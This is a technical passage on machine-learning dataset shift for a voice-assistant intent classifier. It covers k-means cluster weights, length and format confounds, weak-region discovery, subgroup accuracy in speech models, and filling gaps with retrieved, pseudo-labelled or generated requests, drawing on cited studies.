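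If k-means has separated requests by length, the average word count will differ sharply between clusters, and each cluster will mix many topics. In a placebo test, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length and repeated their analysis. The random comments reproduced 81 percent of an apparent political difference in how similar people's comments had become, so length explained most of it. The same test should work for cluster weights. A team can swap each request for a random one of similar length from the pool, assign the replacements to the existing clusters, and recompute the weights. If C still has a weight near 6, the high weight reflects a change in length. A change in length can still cause errors, but "long requests" is too vague to guide the search for new samples. Liu and Shu preferred to correct for length by comparing texts only within bands of similar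 length, and a team could likewise cluster each band separately.

Differences in format cause a similar problem. Suppose annotators typed the training requests, with capitals and question marks, while the production requests come from a speech recogniser that produces neither. K-means may then split the pool by format, so most clusters contain almost only training or almost only production requests. The weights will be close to zero or extremely high, even if customers ask for the same things as before.

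Fan and colleagues saw this kind of separation in a mixture of bill summaries and senators' tweets, where one source dominated some clusters. They correct it with linear erasure, which removes all linear correlation between the embeddings and a chosen label, such as the source, while changing the embeddings as little as possible. On newspaper articles and bills, erasure raised cluster purity with the GIST-small encoder from 0.380 to 0.549, and all ten encoders improved.

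The choice of which label to erase is critical, however, when the goal is to find gaps. Erasing the label "training or production" would give both sets the same average embedding and so hide part of the shift the team is looking for. Erasing "typed or spoken" is safer, but if every training request was typed and every production request was spoken, the two labels are identical and erasing either has the same effect. In that case, it is better to remove capitals and punctuation from the training requests before embedding them.

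### Random seeds and alternatives to k-means

K-means starts from random centres, so its clusters can change with the random seed. According to *TriTopic* (2026), standard implementations of topic clustering often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. This index is 1 when two runs group the texts identically and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. *JE-IRT* (2025) reports stable k-means results over ten seeds for every K tested from 37 to 87, because quality scores barely changed between seeds. But two different groupings can have equally good scores. The paper also found that the clusters were not sharply separated, so their boundaries could shift between runs.

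The clusters don't have to be identical across runs, as long as the same gaps keep appearing. A team can run k-means with ten seeds, give each request the weight of its cluster in each run, and average the ten weights. Requests with a high average belong to a region that does not depend on one set of starting centres. Miller and Alexander also repeated their clustering on random 80 percent samples of the texts and of the embedding dimensions, 100 times each, which tests whether a few texts or dimensions are responsible for a cluster.

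Garrido Ramas and colleagues also tried a method that uses nearest neighbours instead of random centres. For each training request, they counted the training and production requests among its √N nearest neighbours and calculated the weight from those counts. They then resampled the training data with each kind of weight. On SNIPS, a public dataset of requests to an assistant, the share of requests with any mistake fell from 13.3 percent to 12.1 percent with nearest neighbours and 12.6 percent with k-means. On SLURP, a similar dataset, it fell from 34.0 to 33.2 percent with either method. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

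They preferred k-means because a person can read through a cluster and see why it has its weight. In SNIPS, a cluster of questions about specific weather, such as whether it was snowing in California, had a weight of 1.04, while a cluster of general requests for a forecast had a weight of 12. Finding gaps with nearest neighbours requires counting around production requests as well as training requests, because a region without training requests has none to count around.

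*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses neighbour counts to test the whole dataset for shift. It counts how many of the nearest neighbours of reference points, here the training requests, are also reference points. If 10,000 of 15,000 requests are training data and there is no shift, about two thirds of a training request's neighbours should be training requests. A much higher share indicates a shift. The paper gives an exact formula for the variation expected by chance, so the test doesn't need reshuffling. In the paper's experiments, the test was competitive with MMD and its running time grew more slowly, but the experiments covered detecting machine-written text and false statements by language models, not requests to a classifier.

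Density clustering algorithms, such as HDBSCAN, find dense regions separated by sparser ones. They do not need the number of clusters in advance, and they can leave isolated requests unclustered. Leaving requests out helps remove noise but is risky here, because a rare kind of request can look like noise. Density clustering may also merge many topics into one cluster if the embeddings have no clear gaps between topics, as the *JE-IRT* results suggest for exam questions. K-means would at least divide such a cluster into parts small enough to inspect.

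### Empty clusters and sampling error

A cluster with production requests but no training requests has an infinite weight, whether it is the most important gap or just one odd request. The usual solution is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count. In the example with twice as many training as production requests, a team could add 2 to each cluster's training count and 1 to its production count. A cluster with no training requests then has a weight of 2 if it has one production request, and 61 if it has 60. The weight of C barely changes, from 6 to 5.98. Repeating existing examples cannot fill a cluster that has none, so the team has to find new ones.

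Small clusters that are not empty also have unreliable weights. If p and t are a cluster's production and training counts, and P and T are the totals, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from w / f to w × f, where

f = exp(1.96 × √(1/p + 1/t − 1/P − 1/T))

For cluster C, this gives 5.5 to 6.6. A cluster with three production requests and one training request also has a weight of 6, but its interval runs from about 0.6 to 58. The formula is crude for counts this small, but an interval this wide means the weight is no evidence of a gap. The formula also treats requests as independent, so the same request repeated 50 times by one customer counts as 50 pieces of evidence. Limiting how many requests each customer contributes helps.

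With 122 clusters, about six will fall outside a 95 percent range even if nothing has shifted. A permutation test like the one for MMD corrects for this. The team keeps the clusters fixed and repeatedly shuffles the "training" and "production" labels among the requests. After each shuffle, it divides each cluster's difference in shares by its standard error and records the largest result. A cluster counts as underrepresented if its value with the original labels exceeds 95 percent of these maxima. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes K, since the largest value produced by chance tends to grow with the number of clusters. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) likewise computes a new chance baseline for each number of clusters in a study of employment data.

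### Clusters of junk

A cluster can pass all these tests and still be useless as a source of training examples. Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which the company Fiddler's platform monitored searches on a popular online design site, comparing a baseline of 500,000 searches with 1.3 million from the following two and a half months. In the fifth week, drift rose and stayed high, mostly because of one cluster of gibberish and non-English searches. The cause was a change in how the site's data pipeline handled these searches. Anyone who added them to a training set would have mistaken a software change for a change in what customers wanted.

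Reading examples from such a cluster is the only reliable way to recognise it. Fiddler's users asked for help with this, so the platform shows typical examples from each cluster and the words that best distinguish it from the others. Le and colleagues automatically remove requests unrelated to the device's functions.

Whether to discard all junk depends on the classifier. The shopping classifier has to reject background speech and half-finished sentences, so if these keep arriving, adding some examples labelled "not shopping" may reduce false accepts. But these examples should not take up most of the labelling budget just because their cluster has the highest weight.

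## Finding the regions where the model fails

Cluster weights show where training examples are scarce, but the model may still be accurate there. For example, a shopping classifier that has learned from many older grocery orders may classify kitchen requests correctly despite having seen few of them, so labeling more would achieve little. An alternative is to find the regions where the model's errors concentrate and collect new samples there.

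### Why scarce regions are not always weak

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed some or all of one group's examples from the training data and left the test data unchanged. They tested eight combinations of dataset and group, such as women in a dataset for predicting income, and compared how often the model recognised positive cases in that group and in a comparison group. Removing 80 percent of the group's examples did not significantly change the gap between the two groups in any combination. Removing all of them significantly widened the gap in two, from 8 to 21 percentage points for women in the income data, and narrowed it in one. Six of the eight experiments used logistic regression, a simple model whose rules may carry over easily from one group to another.

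Alloula and colleagues offer an explanation for such results. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones, using images of red and green digits. Its accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many of them were in its further training, but its accuracy on digits above 5 dropped sharply when those became rare. The model's internal embeddings of red and green digits overlap, so what it learns from one colour applies to the other. They measure the overlap with the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. If the distance between two groups is at most ε within each class, then for two classifiers that use the same embeddings but were trained on different mixes of the groups,

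difference in accuracy on one group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.03 and a 1-point difference in overall accuracy, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 7 points. Groups further apart tended to be more sensitive to the mix. In two large X-ray models, balancing the data by imaging procedure or view raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A team could check whether the classifier's embeddings of kitchen orders overlap with those of other orders. If they do, extra kitchen samples will probably add little. However, the measured distance between groups tends to be too high in small samples. These experiments also changed the mix while keeping the number of examples fixed.

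A region can also be hard despite having plenty of examples. If 70 percent of requests beginning with "get me" concern shopping and the text gives no further clue, no classifier can be right on them more than 70 percent of the time, however many examples it trains on. Alloula and colleagues found that some of the groups with the lowest initial accuracies barely improved when their share of the data rose.

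*OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a Spanish wake-word detector. Speakers aged 41 to 50 were the best represented age group but had the lowest F1 score (a measure that combines missed wake words and false alarms), at 0.983. Speakers aged 21 to 30 had the highest, at 0.996. But those scores correspond to roughly nine errors in 265 test samples and one error in 115, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

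### Harmful and benign drift

In *Efficiently Mitigating the Impact of Data Drift on Machine Learning Pipelines*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) assume covariate shift and call it harmful if it lowers the model's accuracy. They consider accuracy and the number of examples together, comparing each region before and after the shift.

| Case | In the training data | In production | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
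| 1 | Any | High accuracy | No |
| 2 | Any | Few examples | No |
| 3 | High accuracy, few examples | Low accuracy, many examples | Yes |
| 4 | Low accuracy, few examples | Low accuracy, many examples | Yes |

Case 4 is the simplest because the model was always poor at these inputs, and now they are common. In case 3, accuracy falls even though the correct labels have not changed, probably because the earlier accuracy was measured on too few examples to be reliable. For example, a model that gets 80 percent of one kind of request right will get ten out of ten right about 11 percent of the time.

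A region with many examples and low accuracy both before and after the shift fits none of the four cases. Dong and colleagues assume that a well-trained model is usually accurate where it has many examples, and they explicitly exclude regions that are very hard to learn. But their algorithm can't distinguish such regions from the others. If the ambiguous "get me" requests became more common, it would select them for labelling too.

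### Finding weak regions with a decision tree

The algorithm finds weak regions by training a second, simpler model to predict where the first one goes wrong.

1. Run the model on a labelled test set. Give each example a new label, 0 if the prediction was correct and 1 if it was wrong.
2. Fit a decision tree to the new labels, using the original input features. The tree splits the examples by one condition after another, such as "more than 84 working hours a week", and each path ends in a group called a leaf.
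3. Compute the model's accuracy in each leaf. Every leaf below the overall accuracy counts as a weak region.
4. Compare the weak regions' combined share of the production data with their share of the training data. Retrain only if the share has grown by more than half and also exceeds a second threshold.
5. Send production samples from the weak regions to experts for labelling, starting with the least accurate leaf if the budget is limited. If the model got any of them wrong, add samples and retrain.

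In a dataset for predicting whether people earn over $50,000 a year, a logistic regression model had an overall accuracy of 87.8 percent, but its accuracy was only 40 percent in the region of people who were not living with a spouse and worked more than 84 hours a week. Overall accuracy fell to 79.3 percent when weak regions like this one made up a larger share of the production data, and rose to 88.6 percent when they made up a smaller share.

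The second threshold in step 4 can be too high to catch problems in small regions. Dong and colleagues set it at the share of data in weak regions that would lower the model's performance by 10 percent. Suppose the shopping classifier is 60 percent accurate on kitchen requests, its only weak region, and 95 percent accurate on everything else. If kitchen requests grow from 1 to 12 percent of all requests, overall accuracy falls by less than 4 points, although they now account for more than half of all errors. Their share would have to reach about 28 percent to trigger retraining. A lower threshold would suit a team that cares about such regions.

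The paper is also inconsistent about what to add in step 5. In one place it describes retraining on only the examples the model got wrong, but the formula for the new training set includes all labelled samples from the weak regions. The difference matters for ambiguous requests. If the classifier accepts every "get me" request, its errors are exactly the 30 percent that do not concern shopping. Adding only those would teach it that "get me" requests usually do not concern shopping. Adding every labelled sample from the region keeps the proportions right.

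A decision tree needs features with clear meanings, like the columns of a table, and sentences mostly lack them. For voice requests, a team could use the device type, the number of words or the k-means cluster as features. *AIA²* (2026) instead groups texts by both their embeddings and the model's predictions. Grouping by embeddings alone would leave out how the model behaves, and grouping by predictions alone would put unrelated inputs together.

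### Labelling and retraining costs

Dong and colleagues compared their method with several general drift tests, including two versions of MMD, on three datasets. They split income data by race and sex and trained on one group. They split house sales by construction date and trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919. For household electricity readings, they trained on summer data and used winter data for production. The models were logistic regression, a small neural network and a support vector machine.

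Over 100 batches of production data, the simpler version of the method, which finds weak regions using only existing labels, needed 12 to 23 percent as many expert labels as the drift tests did. Its retraining time was 7 to 20 percent of theirs, and the paper describes the accuracy of all methods as comparable. A fuller version also labels a random 20 percent of every batch to find kinds of input that the old test set lacks. It needed about three times as many labels as the simpler version and was no more accurate. But in a stress test where almost half of the kinds of input in production were new, the fuller version was more accurate in four of nine comparisons and about equal in the other five.

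These savings come from retraining less often as well as from choosing better samples. To isolate the effect of sample choice, the team also compared selection methods using the same number of labels and the same retraining schedule. Sampling from weak regions gave the highest accuracy in eight of nine combinations of dataset and model, ahead of random, uncertainty and diversity sampling. This is the paper's best evidence that a model's errors are a good guide to which samples to label. But the team used the datasets' own labels in place of experts and treated them as always correct.

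They tested whether the method recognises harmful drift on a fourth dataset, which simulates materials under deformation. Fifty batches came from conditions the model had trained on and fifty from conditions it had not. The method classified 98 of the 100 batches correctly; the other two were false alarms. MMD with a Gaussian kernel was right about half the time, no better than guessing. MMD with a learned kernel was also highly accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to compute.

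### Weak groups of speakers

Speech systems raise the additional problem that nobody may know which speakers to compare. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, researchers at Amazon tried two ways of finding speakers whose speech their recogniser transcribed poorly. One used postal areas where a single demographic group made up at least 75 percent of residents. The other used k-means to sort speakers into 50 clusters based on embeddings of their voices. The researchers then selected the 10 percent of clusters where the recogniser's average confidence was lowest.

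The word error rate, which measures how many words the recogniser gets wrong, was 65.0 percent higher for speakers in the low-confidence voice clusters than for other speakers. For the postal areas, the difference was 41.7 percent. The voice clusters also covered 10 percent of the population, compared with 0.8 percent for the postal areas. These results come from different datasets, so they are not strictly comparable, but grouping speakers by voice seems to be a much better way to find those the model fails on than grouping them by address.

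The researchers tried to fix the problem only for the postal areas. They raised those areas' share of the training data from 0.8 to 9.0 percent, using transcripts from a stronger model. The word error rate fell by 5.0 percent there and rose by 1.6 percent elsewhere. Telling the model which group a speaker belonged to, with no new data, reduced errors in the weak group by 10.0 percent. The new data had a modest effect, perhaps partly because postal codes are poor predictors of how people speak. A classifier that used only sound assigned just 40 percent of the added recordings to the weak group.

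### Choosing samples by subgroup accuracy

In *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models*, Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025) describe each recording by properties such as the speaker's age and gender, the speaking rate and the length of silences. They examine every combination of properties that covers at least 3 percent of the recordings. A subgroup's divergence is the model's accuracy on that subgroup minus its overall accuracy. The method merges subgroups that are nearly redundant, takes the two with the most negative divergence, and adds new recordings that match either description.

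One of their tests used Fluent Speech Commands, a dataset of short English commands. They trained on 80 percent of the training set and drew the added samples from the other 20 percent.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap to worst subgroup (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 91.6 | 70.1 |
| Random additions | 92.6 | 52.2 |
| Additions near weak clusters | 89.8 | 47.4 |
| Additions the model got wrong | 95.7 | 48.1 |
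| Additions from the two weakest subgroups | 96.6 | 40.6 |
| All available additions | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Heavier weights on weak subgroups, no additions | 96.5 | 34.5 |

Adding only 226 recordings from the two weakest subgroups raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from about 21 to 56 percent. Targeted additions also produced the highest accuracy of any set of additions on an Italian dataset of commands and an English dataset of emotional speech. Surprisingly, adding the 226 recordings worked better than adding all the available recordings, which included them. Adding everything may dilute the weak subgroups again, but each result averages only three training runs, so the finding needs replication.

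In the last row of the table, giving more weight to existing recordings from weak subgroups produced about the same accuracy as adding new ones and left a smaller gap, which weakens the case for new samples. Combining the two methods gave slightly better results than either alone, with 97.0 percent accuracy and a gap of 33.2 points. Reweighting needs no new labels, so it makes sense to try it first wherever the training set already has some examples from the weak subgroups.

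### Amazon's programme for new customers

People who have just bought a voice assistant try out more of its functions, while experienced users settle on phrases that work. Le, Cortes and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing cohort bias in natural language understanding systems with targeted self-training scheme*, set out to reduce errors on the requests of new customers, whom they define as those in their first seven days. They used four signals to choose requests for labelling:

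- The model had low confidence, or gave different interpretations to similar requests.
- The request was typical of a cluster of requests that the assistant had failed to answer.
- The request came from a region where failures were much more common among new customers than among experienced ones.
- The customer's next remark was a complaint, such as "this is not what I meant".

In the first phase, annotators labelled 8,000 of these requests. In the second, a model trained on them labelled about 13,000 similar requests, which also went into the training data. The team tested both phases on a million German and 800,000 French requests from ordinary traffic.

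In German, errors in identifying what the customer wanted fell by only 0.12 percent after the first phase but by 6.99 percent after the second. In French, they fell by 1.43 percent after the first phase, but after the second they were 0.29 percent above the original level. The machine-labelled requests seem to have helped in German and cancelled the earlier gain in French. The German improvement was uneven, as errors on notifications fell by 41 percent but no other category the paper lists improved by more than about 5 percent.

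The published results do not show whether new customers fared better, because the test requests came from all customers. They also do not separate the effects of the four signals, so it is unclear which were worth using. Complaints are a particularly noisy signal. As Le and colleagues acknowledge in the new-customer study, a customer may complain because the assistant lacks a feature or misheard a word, and more training examples for the language model would fix neither problem.

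### The cost of labels

To count errors, a team needs correct labels for production data. Using an old test set avoids the expense of new labels but misses new kinds of request. A random sample of recent requests includes them but contains few requests from small regions. In a sample of 2,000, a region with 1 percent of traffic has about 20 requests. If the model gets 80 percent of them right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

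Model confidence works as a signal without labels, as in the voice clusters, but like uncertainty sampling it misses confident mistakes. Another way to reduce labeling is to ask annotators for less information. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts with known errors and asks only whether particular errors follow the same pattern, such as misjudging comments about one demographic group. The method reached competitive accuracy on several patterns with 2 to 10 percent of the available answers by asking about the most uncertain cases, though someone still has to find the errors first.

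Labels can also show whether new samples are the right remedy. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) split a subgroup's loss of performance into a part due to covariate shift, for which new samples are a suitable remedy, and a part due to concept drift. *CB-SLICE* (2026) makes a related distinction for models that identify concepts in an input and use them to choose a label. Some weak regions arise because the model misidentifies a concept, and others because it identifies each concept correctly but the combination is rare in its training data. Additional samples are the more obvious remedy for rare combinations.

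### Ambiguous and mislabelled examples

Selecting examples on which the model and the annotator disagree also selects the annotator's mistakes. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5 percent of requests and annotators on 2 percent, independently of each other. Then the classifier alone is wrong on 4.9 percent of requests and the annotator alone on 1.9 percent, so they disagree on 6.8 percent. Of the examples selected this way, 28 percent have wrong labels, compared with 2 percent of all requests.

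Model errors and labelling errors are not independent, because inputs that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In the Amazon speech study, two randomly chosen transcribers disagreed on 26.7 percent of recordings from the low-confidence voice clusters and on 20.0 percent of the others. Having a second annotator check the apparent errors costs much less than relabelling everything, and disagreement between annotators helps identify ambiguous requests.

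### Weak regions that arise by chance

As with cluster weights, some regions will stand out by chance, and searching through combinations of properties means examining many regions. Ten properties with three possible values each define over a million combinations, if a combination can leave properties out. Even with only 200 regions, 50 labelled requests in each and a true accuracy of 95 percent everywhere, about eight regions would show an accuracy of 88 percent or less. The rule that Dong and colleagues use is especially prone to such false findings because it counts any leaf below the overall accuracy as weak, however small the difference. Their tree does limit the number of leaves, though, and its settings can require a minimum number of examples in each.

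Other methods add statistical safeguards. Koudounas and colleagues exclude small subgroups and test each divergence for significance. Slice Finder, an earlier tool that *CASPER* (2026) describes, also tests for significance as it searches combinations of features. Singh and colleagues point out that most methods for finding weak subgroups estimate accuracy without measuring the uncertainty of that estimate. Their method first tests whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of performance, which takes less data than identifying the whole subgroup.

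A simple precaution is to choose the regions using one labelled sample and measure their accuracy again on another before paying for more labels. In the example with 200 regions, the eight regions that scored low by chance would average about 95 percent on the second sample. A team that retrained without this check would see the same recovery and might credit it to the new data.

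## Obtaining and labelling samples for a region

Suppose a team has found that kitchen requests are scarce in its training data and that the shopping classifier often gets them wrong. To get labelled kitchen requests, the team can collect real ones from production and either have people label them or use a teacher model to assign the labels (called pseudo-labels). It can also generate artificial requests.

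| Source | Cost | Realism | Label quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production requests, labelled by people | High, and grows with every label | Real wording | Usually the best, though people disagree on ambiguous requests |
| Production requests, labelled by a teacher model | Low once a teacher exists | Real wording | Depends on how well the teacher knows the region |
| Synthetic examples | Low | Often tidier and less varied than real requests | The generator knows the intended label, but the text may not fit it |

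Clustering reduces the number of requests annotators must read to label a region. If kitchen requests make up 12 percent of traffic, annotators would have to read about 4,200 random requests to label 500 from the kitchen, but only slightly more than 500 if the team samples from a cluster made up almost entirely of kitchen requests. Human labels are also the only ones that do not depend on what a model has already learned about the region. But annotators need permission to read the requests, which privacy rules can forbid.

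### Retrieving real requests

Le and colleagues fill gaps with real requests that a teacher labels. For each cluster, their method works as follows.

1. Average the embeddings of the production requests in the cluster.
2. Take a large pool of unlabelled traffic. Remove requests unrelated to the device's functions and those on which the assistant's model had low confidence.
3. Fetch the remaining requests that lie closest to the average, taking more of them for clusters with a higher weight.
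4. Label them with the teacher, discard labels to which a second, weaker model gives a low probability, and add the rest to the training data.

Averaging only the production requests helps when a cluster is too broad. In the merged grocery cluster described earlier, kitchen requests made up 39 percent of production requests but only 20 percent of all requests. The production average is therefore closer to the kitchen requests than the overall average is, so the search returns requests closer to them.

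The confidence cut-off in step 2 is harder to justify. A model tends to be least confident about the kinds of request it has rarely seen, so the cut-off can remove many of the requests the team is looking for. A confident teacher can also be wrong, and its mistakes then become training labels, a problem known as confirmation bias.

### Generating requests by replacing words

The same team also built a generator using a masked language model, a model trained to fill in hidden words. They further trained a pretrained BERT model on their own requests, each written out with its labels so that the model could take the labels into account. To generate a new request, they hid some words in an existing one and kept the model's most likely replacements. For example, "Set the alarm at nine thirty" might become "set the alarm at eight twenty".

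The choice of which words the generator hides matters because replacing "nine" in a request for an alarm keeps the intent, while replacing "alarm" may change it. Le and colleagues therefore measure how replaceable a word is by counting how often two requests with the same intent differ only in that word. Among the requests "turn the light off", "turn the tv off", "light off" and "tv off", "light" and "tv" each have a count of 2, and the other words have a count of 0. The generator hides the most replaceable words with probability 0.5 and the least replaceable with probability 0.1.

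To check the results, they held back a quarter of their real requests and counted how many generated requests matched one of them. Hiding some words more often than others produced more matches than hiding every word equally often. Using the second most likely replacement also produced more matches than using the most likely one, which tended to restore the original request.

This method can add words that the training set lacks, but it keeps the structure of the original request. It can turn "add oat milk to my basket" into "add baking paper to my basket", but not into "we're out of milk again". It also needs labelled requests to modify, so it can't produce samples from a cluster that has none.

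Le and colleagues also tested the generator on two public datasets, SLURP and ATIS, the latter a collection of questions about air travel. With filtering, the share of requests with any mistake fell from 11.7 to 9.0 percent on ATIS and from 36 to 34 percent on SLURP. Neither test involved production data, so the results show that the generator can enlarge a small training set but don't show that it can cover a region the training set underrepresents.

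### Results in German and Portuguese

On the two commercial assistants, generation lowered the overall error rate about as much as retrieval did. The table shows the relative change in semantic error rate, in percent, for all requests and for the domains that improved or worsened the most.

| Domain | German, generation | German, retrieval | Portuguese, generation | Portuguese, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
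| All requests | −4.59 | −4.59 | −1.59 | −1.74 |
| Daily briefing | −29.92 | −6.42 | +0.04 | −0.61 |
| Sport | −22.09 | −3.76 | −6.59 | −5.28 |
| Recipes | −21.23 | −12.67 | −0.19 | +0.32 |
| To-do lists | −10.50 | −10.30 | +4.46 | +3.90 |
| Home automation | −9.39 | −5.66 | −6.77 | −4.24 |
| General media | −8.46 | −3.56 | +2.38 | −4.02 |
| Global | +0.17 | −7.27 | −2.62 | −2.10 |
| Music | +1.22 | +0.79 | −1.70 | −4.20 |
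| Notifications | +2.31 | −3.63 | +0.16 | +0.33 |

Generation and retrieval had identical German totals but very different results on daily briefings and notifications. Generation cut errors on daily briefings by almost a third, while retrieval cut them by only 6 percent. For notifications, generation made the model worse and retrieval made it better. Le and colleagues suggest that generated requests are less likely to repeat the model's own mistakes but can sound unnatural, while retrieved requests are real customer speech. They expected the two methods to complement each other but published results only for each separately.

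The largest loss was on Portuguese to-do lists, where both methods raised the error rate by about 4 percent. Both used the same cluster weights and the same kind of filter, so the weights or the filter may have caused the loss, rather than the source of the samples. Many of the smaller losses could be due to chance.

### Why cluster labels helped on one dataset and harmed another

Li, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling bias in NLU models*, compared pseudo-labels with generated text when the labelled data are both scarce and biased. They kept about 1 percent of the training data from three datasets and trained a classifier to recognise the intent of each request. They chose this 1 percent in three ways:

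- **Random:** a random sample of all requests.
- **Within classes:** for each intent, one or more seed requests and their nearest neighbours with the same intent. There were four versions of this.
- **Across classes:** several seed requests and their nearest neighbours, whatever their intent.

They then tried to repair the damage. One method ran k-means on the labelled and unlabelled requests, with as many clusters as there were intents. It kept a cluster if at least 1 percent of its requests had labels and at least 80 percent of those labels agreed, and gave the majority label to every unlabelled request in it. Another method gave a 20-billion-parameter language model three examples of an intent and had it generate more. The table shows accuracy in percent.

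| Dataset | Sampling | No additions | Cluster labels | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | Random | 85.8 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| SNIPS | Within classes | 68.5–79.3 | 83.0–88.2 | 89.7–93.3 |
| SNIPS | Across classes | 34.4 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| ATIS | Random | 66.5 | 78.4 | 87.3 |
| ATIS | Within classes | 70.6–76.7 | 46.8–58.8 | 78.5–86.8 |
| ATIS | Across classes | 72.2 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| TOP | Random | 83.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
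| TOP | Within classes | 72.2–77.3 | 56.8–69.4 | 73.8–79.4 |
| TOP | Across classes | 72.8 | 72.1 | 77.6 |

Cluster labels more than doubled accuracy in the worst SNIPS setting, but lowered it by 18 to 26 points on ATIS when the sampling was within classes. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. It probably arises because the seven SNIPS intents cover distinct topics, such as weather, restaurants and music, so each cluster consists mostly of one intent and a few labels are enough to identify it. In ATIS, most requests are about flights and many intents are rare, so k-means tends to split the flight requests into several clusters and group rare intents with them.

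Sampling within classes makes such mixed clusters more likely to get the wrong label. Suppose a cluster has 180 requests about flights and 20 about fares. All the labelled flight requests are near another seed, so the only labelled requests in this cluster are three about fares. Because those three labels agree, the cluster passes the 80 percent test and the 180 flight requests are labelled as fares. Under random sampling, three labels from this cluster would all be fares only about once in a thousand times. Sampling across classes also keeps roughly the right mix of labels around each seed. This would explain why cluster labels did serious harm on ATIS and TOP only with sampling within classes.

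One detail of the SNIPS result is still puzzling. In one of the samples drawn across classes, the classifier had 79 restaurant bookings but only two weather requests. The full dataset has about 2,000 weather requests, so two labels would fall far short of the 1 percent minimum, and that cluster should have received no labels. Perhaps the unlabelled pool was smaller or other samples were less lopsided.

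An ordinary teacher did not help in this setting. When the team trained one on the biased sample and used it to label the other requests, accuracy went from 34.4 to 33.9 percent. A teacher trained on only two weather requests can't reliably recognise others. The commercial teachers that Le and colleagues used had far more training data, but they could have the same weakness in a region which that data doesn't cover.

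Generated text improved accuracy in all 18 settings when the language model could choose from a wide range of words. When it could choose only from the most likely words, the generated text lowered accuracy in four of six settings on TOP. Variety also mattered for real samples. On SNIPS, taking the neighbours of one typical request for each intent gave 68.5 percent accuracy, while using several requests as seeds gave at least 75 percent. This suggests that the retrieval method, which fetches the requests closest to a single average, would probably yield more useful samples if it searched around several different production requests in the cluster.

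### Directing language models at sparse regions

A language model prompted for "shopping requests" will mostly write common ones. *CircuitSynth* (2026) calls this tendency to oversample frequent patterns "coverage collapse". One remedy, described in *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026), is to write prompts that name the kinds of example the training data lack, then use automatic checks to discard malformed output. Another is TreeSynth, a 2025 method that repeatedly divides the space of possible examples into categories and generates examples for each. It works less well when an example belongs to several categories.

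Prompts can also target gaps in embedding space. In *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) reduce the embeddings of the training examples to two or three dimensions and lay a grid over them. In each sparse cell, they pick two examples from opposite sides, average their embeddings and turn the average back into rough text. A stronger language model then writes a new example from this text and the two originals.

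In a test on mathematics problems, the language model Mistral 7B solved 62.0 percent of one benchmark after training on 500 examples generated from targeted starting examples, compared with 35.4 percent when the starting examples were random. With 4,500 generated examples, the advantage shrank to about 2 points (74.6 against 72.3 percent). Targeting seems to matter most when a team can add only a few examples.

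This method has two drawbacks for a deployed classifier. It uses only the training data, so it may add samples in regions where customers never make requests. It also skips empty cells, which may contain the most serious gaps. The team would avoid both problems by comparing training and production data to choose cells, as is done with cluster weights.

Generated requests must also look like real ones. In *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*, Ren, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out that language models rarely produce typos or incomplete sentences unless prompted to, and get the proportions of different styles wrong. Real film reviews in one dataset contained about 13,000 different words, but reviews generated with a simple prompt contained only 1,000. Their method shows the language model a varied selection of real texts, then weights the generated texts to minimise the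 maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them and the real ones.

Accuracy on three datasets rose by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with training on real data alone. Weighting the generated texts, rather than using them all, accounted for less than 0.4 points of this gain. In a week-long test in Huawei's app store, adding synthetic searches to the training data raised advertising revenue per thousand views by 2.86 percent. A team filling gaps in its training set should match the generated texts to production data, because matching them to the training set would reproduce the gaps.

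Using more generators may not add useful variety. *Large Language Model Data Generation for Enhanced Intent Recognition in German Speech* (2025) reports that adding generated text to a small set of voice commands helped a system handle unfamiliar sentences, but text from one language model seemed to help more than a mix from several.

### Are the labels of generated examples correct?

A generator can write a request that belongs to a different category from the intended one. In *How DDAIR you?*, Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026) had two language models write requests for a named intent, given two to five examples of it. They counted a request as ambiguous if its embedding was closer to the average embedding of another intent's examples than to that of its own. In a hospital receptionist dataset with broad intents, over 40 percent of one model's requests were ambiguous when measured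 with two of the three encoders. In two datasets with more specific intents, the share was less than 20 percent.

Dropping the ambiguous requests gave the best results on the hospital data, but made the classifier worse on the other two datasets. Having the language model rewrite those requests, with the wrong intent named in the prompt, worked better on those two, but gained at most about 1.5 points. The two generators, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, are small, and stronger models probably write fewer ambiguous requests.

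Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, work out mathematically how much label error a team can tolerate. They analyse a linear model that learns from real and synthetic examples together. For a single region with n real and m synthetic labels, and equal random noise in both, their result reduces to a simple condition. The synthetic labels help if

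δ² < σ² × (1/n + 1/m)

Here δ is the systematic error of the synthetic labels, and σ² is the random variation of labels within the region. If 70 percent of the region's requests concern shopping, σ² = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With 10 real labels, adding 100 synthetic ones helps if the share they label as shopping is within about 15 percentage points of the true 70 percent. With 1,000 real labels, that share has to be within about 5 points. Synthetic examples can therefore contain more errors and still be useful where real ones are scarce.

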